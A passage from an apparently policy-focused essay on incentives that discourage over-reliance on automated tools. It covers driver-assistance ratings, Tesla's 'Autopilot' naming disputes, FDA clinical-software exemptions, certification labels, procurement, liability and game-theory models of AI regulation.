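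It is hard to tell how many manufacturers took this advice. In January 2026, the IIHS ratings page still listed only the original 14 systems. The Tesla entries were for software from before a December 2023 recall, although Claims Journal's *Tesla, Rivals Get Low Marks for Automated-Driving Technology* (2024) had reported that the institute would test the updated version. A manufacturer that fixed its safeguards after the first round would not have received a better rating.

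The safeguard rating also doesn't count towards the institute's main award. According to IIHS's *Two additional models garner Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026), Tesla's Model Y earned the highest award in September 2026 based on its crash tests, headlights and crash prevention. A buyer could easily assume that the award also covers the car's assisted driving.

Euro NCAP extended its driver-monitoring requirements in 2024, according to ETSC's *"Wide differences" in safety of driver assistance systems says Euro NCAP* (2024), and its 2026 protocol connects its assisted-driving grade to the better-known star rating. A car that offers assisted driving now gets no points for driver monitoring in its star rating unless it earns at least half the points for both driver monitoring and response to steering. This gives manufacturers a reason to care about the safeguards even if few buyers look up the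 separate grade.

Ratings can change products when manufacturers care about the result. IIHS introduced a harder test of crash prevention in 2024. Of the 85 models from 2025 that it evaluated, more than 70% had earned an acceptable or good rating before the test counted towards an award. *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program* (Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan, 2026) estimates the effect of the institute's crash tests, which IIHS (2026) puts at nearly 50,000 lives saved since 1995. This is the institute's assessment of its own programme, and government standards were also improving cars over the same period.

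Safeguards against inattention may be harder to sell than stronger doors, because drivers notice every alert but rarely the structure that would protect them in a crash. Some buyers will prefer a car that doesn't interrupt them, so a rating alone may not be enough.

Voluntary promises have also worked in this industry. Twenty manufacturers pledged to fit automatic emergency braking to nearly all their cars and light trucks in the United States, and they have met the final goal, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). The pledge had a deadline, and anyone could check what share of vehicles had the feature. A pledge by AI providers to "promote appropriate reliance" would have neither a deadline nor a measurable target unless it named a test and a required result.

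### Names and advertising

A provider can undo the effect of good safeguards by telling people they don't need to pay attention. In a survey of more than 2,000 drivers that IIHS published in 2019, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using a system called "Autopilot", compared with a third or less for each of four other system names. Those drivers expected too much of the system, though Tesla's reputation may have influenced some of them as well as the name.

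Euro NCAP awards points for how accurately manufacturers name and advertise their systems. A name containing "assist" or a variation of it earns 10 points, a neutral name earns 5, and a name suggesting more automation than the system has, such as one with "auto" or "pilot", earns none. Accurate advertising earns another 5 points, which the manufacturer loses if testers find even one violation, such as a picture of a driver with her hands off the wheel.

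Losing 15 points did not persuade Tesla to change. In its first gradings, in 2020, Euro NCAP had already criticised the Model 3 for misleading marketing and reduced driver engagement, according to Autocar Professional's *Euro NCAP's New Assisted Driving Grading to reduce safety tech confusion*. Five years later, the Model S lost points for the same reasons.

Regulators with power over sales had more success. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV)'s *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), Tesla's website had described a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat", which its cars could not do. An administrative judge found the terms "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" misleading and proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars. The DMV adopted the findings in December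 2025 but gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of "autopilot" before it would suspend the dealer licence. Tesla stopped using the word in its California marketing and kept its licences, according to the DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026).

Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025) reports Tesla's objection that "not one single customer" had come forward to report a problem. The lack of complaints is weak evidence that nobody was misled. A driver who expects too much of a system has no reason to complain until it fails, and may then blame herself.

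Similarly, Tesla began calling its Full Self-Driving system "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites in October 2026 to help secure approval there, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026). Lambert's *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (2026) reports that Germany had called the old name misleading. Tesla's American website still uses "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". The new name would earn all 10 of Euro NCAP's points, but Tesla adopted it when the company needed permission to sell the system.

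Such enforcement can also be slow. In the Californian case, the advertising began in May 2021, and Tesla stopped using "autopilot" in the state almost five years later. A faster rule could require the provider to test a name before using it, by showing the name and advertisement to a sample of likely users and asking what they would still have to do themselves. If many thought they could stop checking, the provider would have to choose a different name. The same rule could cover a hospital tool sold as an "autonomous diagnostician" when its instructions require a doctor to confirm every result.

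### Exemption for advice that doctors can check

US health law offers a larger reward. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises clinicians from the rules for medical devices, so its developer can sell it without review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, such as patient records or published guidelines, and make its recommendations to health professionals, not patients. The professional must also be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

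The last condition rewards transparency meant to prevent over-reliance. The FDA's guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, explains how the agency interprets this condition. The guidance is not binding, but developers follow it closely because the FDA decides when to enforce the device rules. The guidance recommends that developers describe the software's data, logic and validation in plain language.

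The 2022 version of the guidance treated software that gave one specific recommendation as a device. One of the FDA's reasons was automation bias, because a clinician who sees a single answer may be more likely to defer to it than one who sees a list of options. In January 2026, the FDA relaxed this position. It does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, as long as the software meets the other conditions.

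A good argument for the change is that, under the old approach, a developer could avoid regulation by adding poor options to a list, which would waste the clinician's time and might mislead her. But the developer now has to judge when only one option is appropriate, and the software may be wrong about that. A clinician who sees one recommendation also isn't shown what the software left out.

The exemption's larger weakness is that it applies when clinicians can review the advice, even if they don't. The doctors in Pakistan had the full written case in front of them, but their scores still fell when ChatGPT's advice contained planted errors.

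Exemption can also hide the problem it is meant to prevent, because developers of exempt software don't have to report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused, as manufacturers of medical devices do. Congress could keep the exemption on the condition that developers publish the results of a test with planted errors, showing that clinicians catch a reasonable share of wrong recommendations. Developers would still save the cost of an FDA review.

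### What a certificate tells people

A certification label could bring similar information to people who would never read a test report. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 about AI in low-stakes and high-stakes situations. A label made people more willing to trust and use the AI, especially when the stakes were high. Interviewees thought labels could ease worries about privacy, but that worries about a system's performance would be harder to settle.

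The survey shows that labels raise trust, but its participants were responding to descriptions, so the researchers could not test whether a label led people to rely on good systems and avoid bad ones. The simulated market that Erlei and colleagues studied is better evidence here, since its imperfect accuracy labels did help people choose better systems.

A trust seal that is too easy to get can be worse than no seal. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, compared the safety records of websites with and without a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known certifier. Certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified ones. TRUSTe did little to verify the sites, and untrustworthy sites had the most to gain from looking respectable.

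An AI certifier could face the same problem if it checked only documents. Providers whose tools did badly in real use would be especially keen to buy a certificate. Measuring performance would make an undeserved certificate harder to get, because tool A's provider can't raise the 30% figure by writing a better policy. The certifier should also publish failures, because otherwise buyers can't tell a tool that failed from one whose provider never applied.

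### Public contracts and liability

A large buyer can reward good design without waiting for a certifier. Suppose the hospital from the first example uses its tool for 10,000 patients a year, and 80% of the advice is right. Nurses will make 2,600 wrong decisions with A and 2,240 with B. If a wrong decision costs €500 on average, B saves €180,000 a year, so the hospital should choose it even if it costs €100,000 more.

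EU procurement law lets public buyers weigh quality as well as price. They can also ask for a label if they accept equivalent ones. A tender for a triage tool could therefore award points for how accurately users decide when the tool's advice is wrong, and the contract could require a new test after each major update. Providers would then have a reason to compete on this accuracy, which usage figures don't measure.

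Rewarding these systems through procurement works less well when the buyer doesn't bear the financial losses from mistakes. A welfare agency that wrongly refuses a claim may save money, while the claimant loses her income. If the agency's purchasing staff count only the agency's own costs, they will give too little weight to errors. The tender rules should therefore include the cost to decision subjects, even if only as a rough estimate.

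Lighter liability is the riskiest reward. Legislators could protect a hospital from claims if it used a certified tool and tested its staff. That would encourage testing, but an injured patient would bear the loss if the certifier had made a mistake. Full protection would also remove much of the hospital's reason to look for problems after certification.

A more limited protection can encourage companies to find their own faults. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives a company a defence if it discovers a violation through its own testing. The same reasoning supports lighter sanctions for deployers that report their own problems.

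The EU relies more on rules of evidence than on protection from liability. Its new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A court must presume that a product is defective if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to, or if the claimant shows that the product breaks mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the damage. Courts must also consider how people could reasonably be expected to use the product. If a provider's own tests showed that nurses miss 70% of wrong advice, the provider would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen over-reliance.

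That provider might regret running the test, so lawmakers need to make testing compulsory or treat missing results as evidence against a provider. The directive also covers only some kinds of harm, such as injury and property damage, so it won't help an applicant whom a bank wrongly refused a loan.

### Why certifiers need incentives too

All these rewards depend on honest testing, and testers have their own interests. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Trust AI Regulation?* using evolutionary game theory, in which people tend to copy strategies that have worked well for others. In their model, users choose whether to trust a system, meaning whether to use it. Developers choose whether to pay the extra cost of making it safe, and regulators choose whether to pay the cost of enforcing the rules properly.

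In a simplified example with invented numbers, making a system safe costs a developer €3 million, and being caught with an unsafe one costs €10 million. The developer then has a financial reason to comply only if the chance of being caught is above 30%. Inspections cost the regulator money, so if it gains nothing from doing them well, it will inspect less. Once the chance of being caught falls below 30%, developers will stop making their systems safe. Users who notice this will stop using the systems, including any safe ones that remain.

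Alalawi and colleagues found two ways to encourage safe systems. In the first, the government rewards regulators that do a good job, which produces some safe development and some trust if the system is not too risky for users. In the second, users trust systems only when the regulator is effective, which also leads to safe systems if regulation does not cost too much.

*Media and Responsible AI Governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) extends earlier models by adding commentators who investigate developers or regulators and advise users. Good reporting could partly substitute for regulation, but someone has to pay for it. *Do LLMs Trust AI Regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) has language models play the roles instead of using fixed equations. This produced less trust and less compliance than the equations did, and making trust conditional on good regulation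 sometimes made cooperation worse.

These results depend on strong simplifications. The models treat trust as a choice between using a system and not using it, so they can't represent a nurse who rightly uses a good tool but follows it in the wrong cases. They also assume that the effects of bad systems fall on users, who can opt out, whereas a patient or a loan applicant often can't.

The main lesson still applies to certifiers. A certifier that providers pay has a reason to be lenient, since strict testing may drive providers to a competitor. A government could counter this by publishing how often the tools each certifier approved later failed in use, and by withdrawing recognition from certifiers with poor records. Hospitals could then decide how much to trust a certificate based on who issued it, as users do in the second solution.

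### Keeping a rating accurate

Providers will design for whatever test determines their reward. If the test uses the same 50 planted errors every year, a provider can adjust its display so nurses notice those errors and few others. The tester should use new cases in each round, keep them secret, and take them from several hospitals' files. It should also choose the nurses and obtain the product as an ordinary customer would, so the provider can't prepare a special version.

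Results from daily work offer another check on a system's rating. If nurses got 60% of cases right when the system gave wrong advice in the official test, but only 35% when their hospitals planted similar errors, the test was probably too easy or the provider had designed the system to do well on it. The rating body should then lower the rating and publish the reason.

People can also read more into a good rating than it supports. A driver whose car's assistance is rated "Very Good" may conclude that she can relax, although the rating depends partly on how well the car keeps her attentive. IIHS warns that its ratings apply only to the models it tested, even when the manufacturer uses the same system name on others. A label for a triage tool should likewise specify the task, the users, and what those users must still do. For tool B it could read: "This tool was tested with emergency nurses.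 When it was wrong, the nurses still made the right decision 6 times in 10. Check the patient's notes before accepting its advice."

Updates are a harder problem because they can change a product suddenly. Euro NCAP's star ratings normally last six or seven years, according to The Car Expert's *Euro NCAP sets new safety standards for 2026*. But Euro NCAP notes that Tesla can improve its system remotely at any time, and an update could also make the system worse. The provider of a tool built on a language model may not control the change, since another company may replace the underlying model.

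Even a clear improvement can make a rating outdated. If an update raised the share of right advice from 80% to 95% for both triage tools, and nurses responded to each kind of advice as before, A would overtake B, by 82.3% to 80.9%. But people tend to check a system less as it becomes more accurate, so B's 60% could fall after the update.

A rating should therefore apply to a named version and lapse when the provider changes the model, the display or the intended users. After a minor correction, the tester could repeat only the wrong-advice part of the test. Detecting a fall from 60% to 45% takes about 173 judgements for each version, or more if each nurse judges several cases. Until those results are in, the label should give the old figures with the version they came from and mark the new version as untested.
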